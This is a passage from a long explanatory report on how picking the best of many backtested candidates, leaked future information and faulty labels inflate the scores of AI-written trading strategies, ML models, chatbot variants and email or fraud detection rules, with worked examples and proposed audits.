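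Luck could explain much of the winner's Sharpe ratio of 1.69. Over five years a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45, so the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill should reach about 2.53 × 0.45 = 1.13. Gençay's estimate, based on the spread of the 102 recorded trials, was 1.21. The winner beat that by about one standard error. Gençay converts this into a deflated Sharpe ratio, which is the estimated probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the best expected from that many trials by luck alone. On the selection data alone, it was 0.86, below the 0.95 that Gençay required.

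The search can't explain the whole fall, though. Holding the stocks involved no selection by the agent, and the Sharpe ratio of doing so still fell from 1.15 to 0.60. In the experiment with funds, Gençay also ran a single trial of his own trading idea, which he had written down before seeing any results. Its Sharpe ratio fell from 0.34 to −0.15.

Claude Sonnet 5 searched more widely than GPT-4.1. Its 80 valid strategies used 39 different combinations of components, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1. But its best strategy was weaker in the selection period and lost money afterwards.

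Gençay also repeated the search five times with GPT-4.1 and a smaller budget, which gave 18 trials per run. All five runs produced the same type of strategy, which trades on sudden rises in volatility. All five winners made money on the held-out data, with returns of 26% to 33% and Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but holding the stocks would have earned more. None passed, because their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. The five results amount to little more than one observation, because three of the winners were nearly identical and all five traded the same stocks over the same four years.

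Gençay calls a strategy certified when the 95% confidence interval for its held-out Sharpe ratio lies entirely above zero. The two strategies certified in the experiment with funds were both passive. The interval was 0.24 to 1.53 for SPY and 0.07 to 1.46 for holding all 39 funds, so the test can detect a real return when there is enough data. A profit on new data isn't enough by itself. The random portfolio made 23% in nine years because most of what it could buy went up.

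One agent system has a better record. *EvoQuantLab* (2026) used development data to select the system's best trading signal for each of three markets, then froze the signals and ran them on held-out data. All three stayed profitable, with an average information ratio of 2.521. The information ratio resembles the Sharpe ratio but measures returns against a benchmark. The result shows that a selected strategy can hold up on new data, but a test of three signals by the people who built the system doesn't establish how often such searches succeed.

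### Re-tests of published strategies

The choice of stocks and dates can also cause search inflation. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-tested FinMem and FinAgent, two trading agents built on language models. The agents' developers had tested them over about six months on five or six well-known stocks.

FinMem's published Sharpe ratio for Tesla was 2.68. When Li and colleagues ran it on the same six months, they got 0.40 with GPT-4o and 0.93 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The original paper left out details such as trading costs, so the two tests may have differed in several ways. Over all the years available between 2004 and 2024, FinMem's Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 0.64, and simply holding the stock would have given 0.63. The standard error over six months is 1.4, so the published 2.68 is less than two standard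 errors above zero, even before adjusting for the choice of stock.

Li and colleagues then drew stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at each date, including companies that later left the market. On 91 randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Buying and holding also beat both agents by a statistically significant margin on stocks chosen by two other methods. Some of this history may have been in the language models' training data, which should have helped the agents.

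*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which contained a trading test. The median test covered only 12 months, and 51% of the tests deducted no trading costs. Seven papers adjusted a result for the number of trials. Another 23 gave a count of trials, but 13 of those counted repeat runs of a single strategy rather than the number of alternatives tried.

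Thirteen papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. With one year of data, the best of ten strategies with no skill should score 1.57. Zhang had also predicted that papers with shorter tests would report higher Sharpe ratios, but thirteen papers were too few to show this. The papers came from one curated collection, language models coded them, and Zhang sells research tools in this area. He published the codes and supporting quotes so that others can check them. The audit shows that most of the published evidence is inadequate for detecting whether the strategies fail, but, as Zhang points out, it doesn't show that they do.

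### Two fleets in live markets

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two large groups of agents that their own laboratory operated. The first group traded real cryptocurrency in 3,505 customer-funded accounts, one agent per account, for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half its starting value. But conditions were harsh, since the agents could trade only twelve highly speculative tokens, each trade cost 2.3%, and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest token.

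The second fleet had 500 to 599 agents and traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. In the latest four days measured, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the human accounts made a profit. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may overrepresent successful traders. But the simulation overstated the agents' results, because it assumed they always got the displayed price.

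The two fleets are relevant because some gates promote an agent on its track record, although neither fleet tests the best of many backtests. In the second fleet, an agent's track record barely predicted its later results. The rank correlation between the agents' results in one period and the next was 0.018, so choosing the leaders for more autonomy would have worked no better than choosing at random. Even with identical instructions, profits differed by about $3,500. Barton and colleagues twice identified a group of agents as the only profitable one, then withdrew both claims after checking which dates the profits came from.

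### What the failures can prove

Gençay's main test had little chance of certifying a moderately good strategy. To be certified, a strategy needs a measured Sharpe ratio about two standard errors above zero, and the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years of data. The table shows the consequences, using a normal approximation.

| True Sharpe ratio | Chance of certification with 4 years | Chance with 9 years | Years needed for an 80% chance |
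|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 14% | 87 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 44% | 22 |
| 1.0 | 52% | 85% | 8 |
| 1.69 | 92% | over 99% | 3 |

If GPT-4.1's winning strategy had a true Sharpe ratio of 1.69, it would probably have passed the test on the four held-out years. Its failure is good evidence against that figure, but a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 would also have failed about four times in five. The US stock market would have failed too, because SPY's ratio of 0.67 over the same four years is only 1.3 standard errors above zero. Trend-following on the funds returned 55% over nine years and still did not pass.

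Live contests are usually far shorter. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes one that lasted 24 trading days, during which the S&P 500 fell by 6.9% and only one of nine models made money. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over 24 trading days has a standard error of more than 3.

The models in these studies are also weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. A better model might find strategies with a real edge, so the failure of every discovery in Gençay's tests, the weak results of FinMem and FinAgent, and the losses of the two fleets could all depend on the model used. Some evidence suggests that a better model wouldn't change much over short horizons. Barton and colleagues gave three frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. But they replayed past situations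 and didn't ask the models to search for strategies.

Five years of returns are equally noisy whichever model wrote the strategy, so the best of 100 independent strategies without skill should still reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.13. A stronger model could reduce the problem by proposing better candidates, or worsen it by testing thousands of them instead of the hundred that GPT-4.1 tested.

### From Sharpe ratios to precision

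These percentages do not apply directly to a precision gate. If none of 100 strategies has any skill, the best one's Sharpe ratio is entirely luck and is expected to fall by 100% on new data. With the same amount of luck, the precision of the best of the 100 email rules in the running example is expected to fall by only 6%, from 0.954 to 0.90.

Lasting effects are also unusually hard to find in markets, because real effects are small compared with the noise and competitors work to remove them. Many agent tasks are easier, and a rule that recognizes a phishing campaign may be right nearly every time. But attackers change their methods when a filter starts to catch them, so a rule can get worse even if its original score contained no luck. Dates can help explain a decline here, as they did for McLean and Pontiff. A drop on the first new mail after the search is more likely to come from search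 inflation, while a slow decline over the following months suggests that the attacks have changed.

The largest practical difference between trading strategies and email rules is how quickly new evidence arrives. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to have a 50% chance of certification. An email rule that flags 200 messages a month can be tested on 200 new matches within a month, provided that people label them. A rule with a true precision of 0.90 has only a 0.8% chance of getting at least 190 of those 200 right.

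## What happened to selected models and rules outside trading

People and agents also pick winners from many scored candidates when they build machine-learning models, release chatbots or write security rules. Some studies of these choices found search inflation, and others found very little. Several of the best-known figures combine search inflation with other effects, so it matters what each study measured.

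### Agents that build machine-learning models

MLE-bench tests AI agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. An agent writes and runs code for up to 24 hours, then submits one solution. It wins a medal if the solution's score on a hidden test set would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

During their search, the agents in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) trained each candidate on four fifths of the available data and scored it on the remaining fifth. They repeated this for every fifth, averaged the results to get a validation score, and submitted the candidate with the highest score. For one agent, validation results kept improving through the 24 hours, while test results levelled off and even fell slightly.

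Toledo and colleagues then calculated that if the agents had chosen their final candidates by test score, the share of attempts that won a medal on 22 competitions would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points. The best agent actually won a medal in 47.7% of attempts. Using test scores throughout the search would have given two of the four agents no further gain, so their entire loss from not using test scores came from the final choice.

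Those 9 to 13 points are closer to regret than to search inflation, because they compare the candidate an agent chose with the one that had the best test score. They also overstate what the agent could have gained by choosing better, since the best test score is partly luck and a real agent can't see test scores in advance. The validation scores were still useful. Each agent would have gained about 10 points if it could have submitted its top three candidates by validation score and kept the best result, so good solutions were usually ranked near the top.

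*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, attributes the problem to faulty measurement. Earlier agents reported their own scores, so a bug in a candidate's code could raise its score. Candidates could also win because a random split of the data happened to suit them. The new agent sets aside two separate tenths of the labelled data, one to guide the search and one to choose the final candidate. A separate program does the scoring, and the agent never sees the labels.

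With these and other changes, the agent kept improving over a longer search. On average, it would have beaten 81.5% of a competition's entrants after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noisy evaluation, not from memorizing the data.

A candidate that wins because its test split was easy has an inflated score even if it memorized nothing, so a gate can wrongly pass it. When easy splits are the problem, testing every candidate on the same cases reduces their effect on which one wins, though an easy set can still lift the winner over a fixed pass mark.

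### Choosing which chatbot to publish

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Several of the study's researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

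To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted one model twice without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the practice, but their paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

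LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation's results depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. In its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise.

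Search inflation comes from ordinary noise, and the two sides' figures are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. The intervals for the identical copies extend about 21 points each way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the top scorer among 27 equally good variants should score about 2.03 × 11 = 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is plausible if those scores are based on more votes. Noise alone therefore adds roughly 10 to 25 points to the top score.

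A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that voters actually prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique of the simulation, argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find the better variant. That is a fair point about ranking, but it doesn't make the published score accurate.

Chatbot Arena also has an advantage over a gate that checks a score once, because people keep voting after the developer has chosen a model. LMArena argues that this makes the bias disappear quickly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. But if the score combines old and new votes, the new ones only reduce the inflation caused by luck in the old ones. With 2,000 votes before the choice and 2,000 after it, half the inflation remains, while a score based only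 on the new votes would have none.

New votes on Chatbot Arena wouldn't reveal whether a model suits that test better than other uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that this benchmark uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with live voters.

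### A clinical agent that got worse

In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026), Cagan, Fard and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital studied Pythia, an agent system that revises its own prompts. The prompts instructed a language model to read clinical notes and decide whether each patient had a given symptom. Clinicians had labelled 400 notes. Pythia used 200 for development, studying its errors and rewriting the prompt over seven iterations, and the researchers kept the other 200 for validation.

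They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity, the share of true cases that the system finds. It runs from 0 to 1, and a system that finds no true cases scores 0. In a separate experiment, they added a "guiding agent" that ordered a change of direction whenever results stopped improving.

| Symptom | Share of notes | First version, validation F1 | Seventh version, validation F1 | Guiding agent, development F1 | Guiding agent, validation F1 |
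|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Nobody chose the seventh version for its score, so search inflation can't explain the fall from the first version to the seventh, even though the fall looks like overfitting. When Cagan and colleagues did choose by development score, the first version was best for all three symptoms, so the revisions hadn't improved even the score they were meant to raise. Pythia kept overcorrecting, and for brain fog its sensitivity swung between 0 and 1.

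The guiding agent's F1 score for brain fog fell from 0.47 on the development notes to zero on the validation notes, which looks more like search inflation. But 3% of 200 notes is only six cases, so a few notes could produce most of that gap. For shortness of breath, the validation score was slightly higher than the development score.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), CLAI's summary of its own research, recommends selecting a version afterwards instead of steering the process: "Let it run, then pick the best outcome." This worked with seven versions because it meant returning to the first. With hundreds of versions, picking the best outcome produces search inflation.

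The study also shows that a gate can fail without search inflation. Some versions found no brain fog at all but would have passed a gate that required 95% accuracy. They scored 95% to 97% because nearly all the notes were negative.

### What Sublime Security measured

Bertiger and colleagues' benchmark of ADÉ is the published evaluation closest to the running example. The company removed a human-written rule from ADÉ's knowledge base, gave the agent one malicious message that the rule would have caught, and had it write its own rule. The researchers ran both rules on about 45,000 emails from a 14-day period, with hand-checked labels. They list 18 human rules but report results for 11, without explaining the difference.

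Each rule's score is the average of two fractions. One is its precision, and the other is the share of its flagged messages that were malicious and that no other rule had caught. The second fraction rewards rules that add something new. Adding up the published counts for the 11 pairs gives:

| | ADÉ's rules | Human rules |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 756 | 3,411 |
| Malicious | 740 (97.9%) | 3,345 (98.1%) |
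| Malicious and caught by no other rule | 588 (77.8%) | 2,428 (71.2%) |
| Average score per rule | 0.83 | 0.86 |

ADÉ's rules were about as precise as the human ones but much narrower. Bertiger and colleagues expected this, because a human author designs a rule around a broad type of attack, while ADÉ worked from a single message. ADÉ scored higher in five of the pairs, lower in five, and the same in one.

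Ten of ADÉ's 11 rules raised no false alarms. The other, a rule for emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, raised 16 false alarms and had a precision of 88%. Four of the ten rules with no false alarms flagged fewer than ten messages each, too few to establish their true precision.

These are good results, but the design can't show whether the search inflated them. The researchers held out the human rules, which shows that ADÉ didn't copy them, but not that the emails were new to it. The paper doesn't state whether the searches ADÉ used to revise its rules covered the same 45,000 emails. If they did, the 97.9% is an in-sample score. Otherwise, it is a fair estimate of precision on other mail, but there is no score from the search to compare it with. The only count of attempts, one to three per rule, is for writing valid syntax.

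The company's developers could also overfit the benchmark. They use the same list of held-out rules in every run and plan to use the framework to improve ADÉ. If they keep the versions of ADÉ that score best on those rules, the benchmark will gradually come to overstate how well ADÉ does on other rules.

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's benchmark for similar agents, tested 16 model configurations on writing rules to detect attacks that the researchers had staged on real computer systems. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1. Staging the attacks gives reliable answers to grade against, but it can't show how a rule would perform on a customer's later traffic.

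### Why some reused tests have held up

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* cites two 2019 studies as evidence that improvements on old machine-learning benchmarks largely carry over to new data, even though researchers have reused the same public test sets for years. In theory, this reuse should have made the published scores nearly meaningless. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Roelofs and colleagues examined Kaggle competitions, where teams submit repeatedly against the same hidden data.

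This is strong evidence that a reused test can still identify better models. It is weaker support for a gate, because improvements can carry over to new data even if every score is several points too high. The evidence also comes from conditions that may not apply to an agent testing email rules.

The most obvious difference is test size. The experiments in *What Fits* that measured accuracy used between 5,000 and 50,000 validation cases. If 100 independent candidates each have a true accuracy of 0.90, the best score is expected to be about 1.1 points too high on 5,000 cases, 0.3 points on 50,000, and 5.4 points on the 200 cases in the running example.

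Similarity between models may also have protected the benchmarks from overfitting. Overlapping versions of an email rule get some of the same protection, but it is weak when an agent removes known false alarms one by one.

Kaggle teams also get less feedback than the agent in ADÉ's searches, because they learn little more than their scores, while the agent learns about individual errors. In *What Fits*, agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. Limiting feedback therefore needn't make a search less effective, at least when the agent has plenty of separate training data, though an agent that writes a rule from one reported message has much less.

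The paper's explanation is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words. After one agent had searched for a good model, another summarized its strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, given only the summary and the training data, largely matched the original performance. A summary this short has little room for the quirks of particular validation cases. When the researchers let agents exploit the validation data, the extra gains disappeared in the models rebuilt from summaries. Checking for this loss identified every checkpoint that had exploited the data and wrongly flagged 9% of those that had not.

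Some email rules should pass the same test. "Flag an attached email that contains an image file with hidden code" is short and describes how an attack works. A rule with fifteen exceptions for particular senders can't be shortened without dropping exceptions, some of which may matter only for the mail in the backtest.

A short description doesn't remove the need for data, however. *What Fits* gives a guarantee for agents that learn only whether they have improved. With 5,000 cases, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the final model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, at 95% confidence. With only 200 cases, the margin grows to 23.5 points. The actual error may be far smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to show that a model meets a 95% pass mark.

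### The comparison that would settle it

None of the studies above compares the precision that let a rule activate automatically with the precision it had on later mail. A company that runs such a gate could make the comparison from its own records:

1. For every rule the agent writes, save the first draft, the final version, the backtest score of each and the number of revisions.
2. Run both versions on the mail that arrives afterwards. Only a final version that passed the gate acts on its matches, and the rest just record theirs.
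3. Have people label the new matches, including quarantined messages, without knowing which version flagged them.
4. Compare how far the precision of each version fell between the backtest and the new mail.

The first draft serves as a control because the agent wrote it before seeing any backtest results. A fall in its precision should therefore mostly reflect changes in the mail or the attacks. If first drafts lose two points of precision on average and final versions lose six, the search probably accounts for the other four. The company should include rules that failed the gate, because picking only those that passed would favor first drafts with lucky scores. If the search is responsible, the extra fall should be larger for rules the agent revised more often.

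This wouldn't require an unusual amount of data. If a rule has a true precision of 0.90 and flags 200 messages in each period, the measured change in its precision has a standard error of about three percentage points. Averaging over 50 independent rules reduces that to 0.4 points, enough to detect a fall of one or two points. ADÉ's rules in the benchmark were narrower, with a median of 35 flagged messages. With rules that size, the company would need nearly 300 to get the same standard error, and somewhat more to distinguish the fall in the final versions' precision from the fall in the first drafts'.

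## Keeping future information and unreliable labels out of the test

A rule's precision can fall on new mail even if nobody searched for a good score. The backtest may have used information that the rule won't have when it runs, which is known as leakage, or it may have checked the rule's decisions against incorrect labels. A designer has to fix both faults before correcting the score for the number of trials, because that correction only accounts for luck.

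### A strategy that already had the next day's prices

Gençay showed this by running a strategy alongside his agent's search that was deliberately leaked each stock's return for the following day. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the selection data and 51.5 on the held-out data. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, the estimated probability that its performance exceeded what luck in the search could explain, was 1.00.

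That verdict was correct, because a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 over five years is more than 75 standard errors above zero, which luck couldn't explain. The held-out data didn't expose the leak either, because they contained the same next-day returns. Gençay made the leak extreme on purpose, and any trader would be suspicious of a Sharpe ratio of 35. A smaller leak is harder to spot because it produces what looks like an ordinary good result.

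Suppose an agent writes a rule that flags invoices from unfamiliar senders unless the recipient replied. The old mail contains 250 invoices from unfamiliar senders, 190 malicious and 60 legitimate, and recipients replied to 50 of the legitimate ones. The rule flags the other 200 and passes the gate with a precision of 0.95. When a live invoice arrives, nobody has replied to it yet, so the rule would flag all 250 and its precision would be 0.76. Testing the rule on another month of old mail would give about 0.95 again, because that mail also includes the later replies.

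### Using only what was known at the time

To prevent this, the dataset needs to store when each value became available, which may be later than the date it describes. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that bought a stock for one day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the backtest traded on them at prices set before the news. When Wang used publication times and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

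Databases also overwrite old values. Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). A sender's reputation score has the same problem if the system keeps only the latest score.

An agent that can search the web has another way to find the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines' date filters are unreliable, partly because pages change without getting a new date. The ranking can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. An agent investigating an old phishing email could find a report, published a week later, that lists the sender's domain as malicious. The safe option is to have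 the agent search a saved copy of the sources as they stood at the time.

Telling the agent not to use later information is a weak safeguard. Gençay instead left the next-day return off his agent's list of approved components, and the software rejected any component not on the list.

Wang also describes a test for leaks that replaces all data after a chosen date with random values and replays the agent's recorded decisions. If any of the agent's inputs up to that date change, future information is leaking. The test caught all 48 planted leaks when the chosen dates were days on which the agent made decisions, but missed 12 when the dates were fixed points in the period. A leak that lasts one evening shows up only if the data change on that evening. For an email rule, the equivalent is to randomize everything recorded after a message arrived and confirm that the rule's decision stays the same.

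### Related cases on both sides of a split

A test on separate data also fails if the two sets contain copies of the same case. Attackers often send one email to many people. If someone randomly splits old messages in half, a campaign of five messages has a 94% chance of appearing in both halves. A rule that recognizes only that campaign's subject line will do well on both halves and catch nothing once the campaign ends.

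The remedy is to group messages by shared links, attachments or sending servers, and put each campaign entirely in either the training set or the test set. If the rule will also run for new customers, each customer's mail should stay in one set too. A designer who only wants the rule to catch the rest of a known campaign can test it on that campaign's later messages, but the result won't show whether the rule recognizes new attacks.

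Splitting by date is closer to how a rule will be used, but the outcomes of cases before the split may become known only after it. McCormack gives this as one reason that fraud rules do well in backtests and then fail, in *We automated fraud rule deployment and our reaction cycle barely moved*. He writes for Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, and gives no figures. Suppose the test period starts on 1 July and a payment's outcome can take 60 days to emerge. A payment made in June may have a fraud label that arrived in August. An agent working on 1 July couldn't have used that label, and the label may reflect the same wave of fraud that the test covers.

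The search data should therefore leave out all payments made after 2 May, because their outcomes might not have been final by 1 July. Keeping the ones that already had a label would introduce a different bias, because early labels are mostly reports of fraud. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, also recommends an embargo, a time gap between the search data and the test data. The gap reduces the remaining overlap, such as an attack still under way on the split date.

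### Models that remember the test period

A language model may have learned what happened during the test period from its training data. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the stock had gone up or down. Kodak's share price more than quadrupled during trading on 29 July 2020, after news of a government loan, and the model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. For dates after the end of its training data, it almost always answered that it didn't know. Its forecasts of returns from headlines were more accurate for the companies and dates it seemed to remember.

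In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect on trading results by running five agents built on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, in two six-month periods. The market rose 13.8% in the 2021 period and 13.4% in the 2024 period, but the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the 2024 period. In a separate test, three language models averaged 85% to 93% accuracy, depending on the type of question, on questions about market events in 2022 and early 2023.

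The memory test is convincing, but the fall in the Sharpe ratios is weaker evidence. The difference between two six-month Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 2, so a fall by half could be noise. The results from the five agents also aren't independent, because the agents use the same model and trade the same stocks.

Comparisons before and after a cutoff can also mislead because performance can fall over time without leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after their cutoffs. The models couldn't have memorized any of the answers, but four of the five still did better on the earlier questions. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, which helps them with events soon afterwards. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish this kind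 of decline from one caused by leakage.

Even a vague memory of the outcome can make a model's forecasts look much more accurate. Suppose memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the estimate the model would have made without it to the true outcome. The remaining error is 1 − w times its original size, so the squared error, a common way to score forecasts, is (1 − w)² times its original size. If memory moves the forecast halfway, the squared error falls by 75%.

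Memory doesn't always improve a score, though. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, could recall how individual stocks had moved in 2022. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for moves after its cutoff. Yet when it had market data, its forecasts were no better with the companies' names than without them. Names can still affect decisions. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a model advised buying more of a Chinese stock when it was given the ticker, but declined to trade in all 25 cases when it was given the same numbers without the ticker.

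Telling a model to ignore events after a given date doesn't keep its knowledge of them out of the test. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on multiple-choice questions about past prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. When GPT-5 was told to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of answers it reported as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

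The best remedy is to test on cases from after the model's release, or at least after its training cutoff. The release date is safer because developers don't guarantee the cutoffs they publish. Paleka and colleagues found signs that GPT-4o knew of an event from the month after its stated cutoff, and *Fake Date Tests* (2026) recommends the release date for the same reason. This remedy is still rare in trading research. In Zhang's audit, 51 papers had a test that might overlap the model's training data, and 50 of them did nothing to control for it.

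Testing after the model's release leaves little data, which is a bigger problem for trading strategies than for email rules, and the wait for new data starts again whenever the agent moves to a newer model.

The risk is probably also smaller for email rules, because a company's private mail is unlikely to be in the training data. But published reports about attacks are more likely to be included, so an agent could write a rule for old mail that lists domains it remembers from those reports, including some that nobody had identified as malicious when the mail arrived.

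### When the recorded answers are wrong

Measured precision also depends on the labels, which are the recorded answers for past cases. The table shows how label problems can change it for a fraud rule. In every row, the rule flagged 200 payments and 180 of them are fraudulent, so its true precision is 0.90.

| Problem | How the test treats it | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reported 18 of the frauds yet | Counts them as legitimate | 0.81 |
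| Nobody has reported 18 of the frauds yet | Leaves out every payment without a report | 1.00 |
| An older system blocked 60 of the payments, 58 of them fraudulent | Leaves out the blocked payments | 0.87 |
| An older system blocked 60 of the payments, 58 of them fraudulent | Counts all 60 as fraud | 0.91 |
| Analysts mislabelled 5% of cases at random | Treats the labels as true | 0.86 |
| Analysts labelled 10 of the 20 legitimate payments as fraud | Treats the labels as true | 0.95 |

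Fraud is often reported late. McCormack writes that a chargeback, in which a bank reverses a payment after a customer disputes it, can take weeks to arrive, and that some scam victims never report anything. Waiting solves the delay but not the missing reports. If the test counts every unreported payment as legitimate, a rule that catches unreported fraud looks worse than it is.

Blocked payments are harder to deal with because their outcomes will never be known. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that wanted to test an AI system on its past loans. If the system would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, the lender could check the repayment record to see who was right. But it had no record to check when the system would have approved a loan that the officer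 refused.

This could make an AI system that approves loans look better than it is. The officers may have refused applicants for good reasons that they never wrote down, so approved loans are likely to be safer than refused ones that look similar in the data. The direction of the bias depends on which cases are missing. In the payment example, leaving out the blocked cases makes the AI system look worse than it is, because the old system had blocked the most obvious frauds.

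Statistical adjustments may not solve this. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard adjustments often fail even when the data include everything the human decision-makers considered. If loan officers always refused a certain kind of applicant, there are no loans to similar applicants to learn from.

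A more cautious approach, which D'Amour explains, is to calculate the result twice, first assuming that all the unseen cases went badly and then that they all went well. In the payment example, 122 of the 140 payments with known outcomes were fraudulent. If none of the 60 blocked payments was fraudulent, the rule's precision is 122/200, or 0.61. If all of them were, it is 182/200, or 0.91. The range is wide, but the rule fails either way because even the highest value is below 0.95. A rule should pass only if its lowest value meets the threshold.

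Treating past human decisions as the truth can make a rule look better or worse than it is. Random mistakes usually make a good rule look worse. If analysts mislabel 5% of cases at random, even a perfect rule will score about 0.95, and one with a true precision of 0.96 will score about 0.91 and probably fail.

Mistakes that the agent shares with the analysts raise its test score. In the last row of the table, the rule flags ten legitimate payments that analysts had also taken for fraud, so the test counts them as correct. An agent that learns from the analysts' decisions is likely to learn the same mistakes. A high score on a benchmark like Unit21's golden set of past analyst decisions shows that the agent agrees with those analysts, but both may be wrong about the same cases.

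A company can check how reliable the labels are by having other people relabel a random sample of the flagged cases without seeing the agent's decision or the original label. The sample should include cases where the agent and the label agree, because only in those cases can both be wrong in the same way.

### When attacks become rarer

Even with perfect labels and no leakage, precision measured on past mail may be wrong for today's mail if the share of malicious messages has changed. Suppose a rule catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless mail. The table shows its results on 100,000 messages.

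| | 2% of mail is malicious | 0.5% of mail is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious messages | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| Harmless messages | 98,000 | 99,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | about 100 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The rule distinguishes the two kinds of mail equally well in both columns and quarantines almost the same number of legitimate messages. Its precision falls because there are fewer attacks to catch.

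Adding extra attacks to a test set can exaggerate precision in the same way. If half the messages in the set were malicious, this rule's precision would be 0.999. On real mail, it would reach 0.95 only if at least 2.3% of messages were malicious.

The general formula is

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of mail that is malicious, s is the share of attacks the rule catches and f is the share of harmless mail it wrongly flags. A gate designer can put the current value of π into the formula to update an old score. This works only if s and f have stayed the same, and they may not have if attackers have changed their methods. Estimating s also requires labels for some of the mail that the rule didn't flag, since that is where the missed attacks are.

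### Preparing a historical dataset

The steps are in this order because later ones rely on earlier ones. For example, splitting the data correctly requires knowing how long the labels take to arrive.

1. Write down what the agent will decide and the exact moment at which it has to decide.
2. For each field, find out when its value became available. Remove any field that was filled in or changed after the decision, unless the original value can be recovered.
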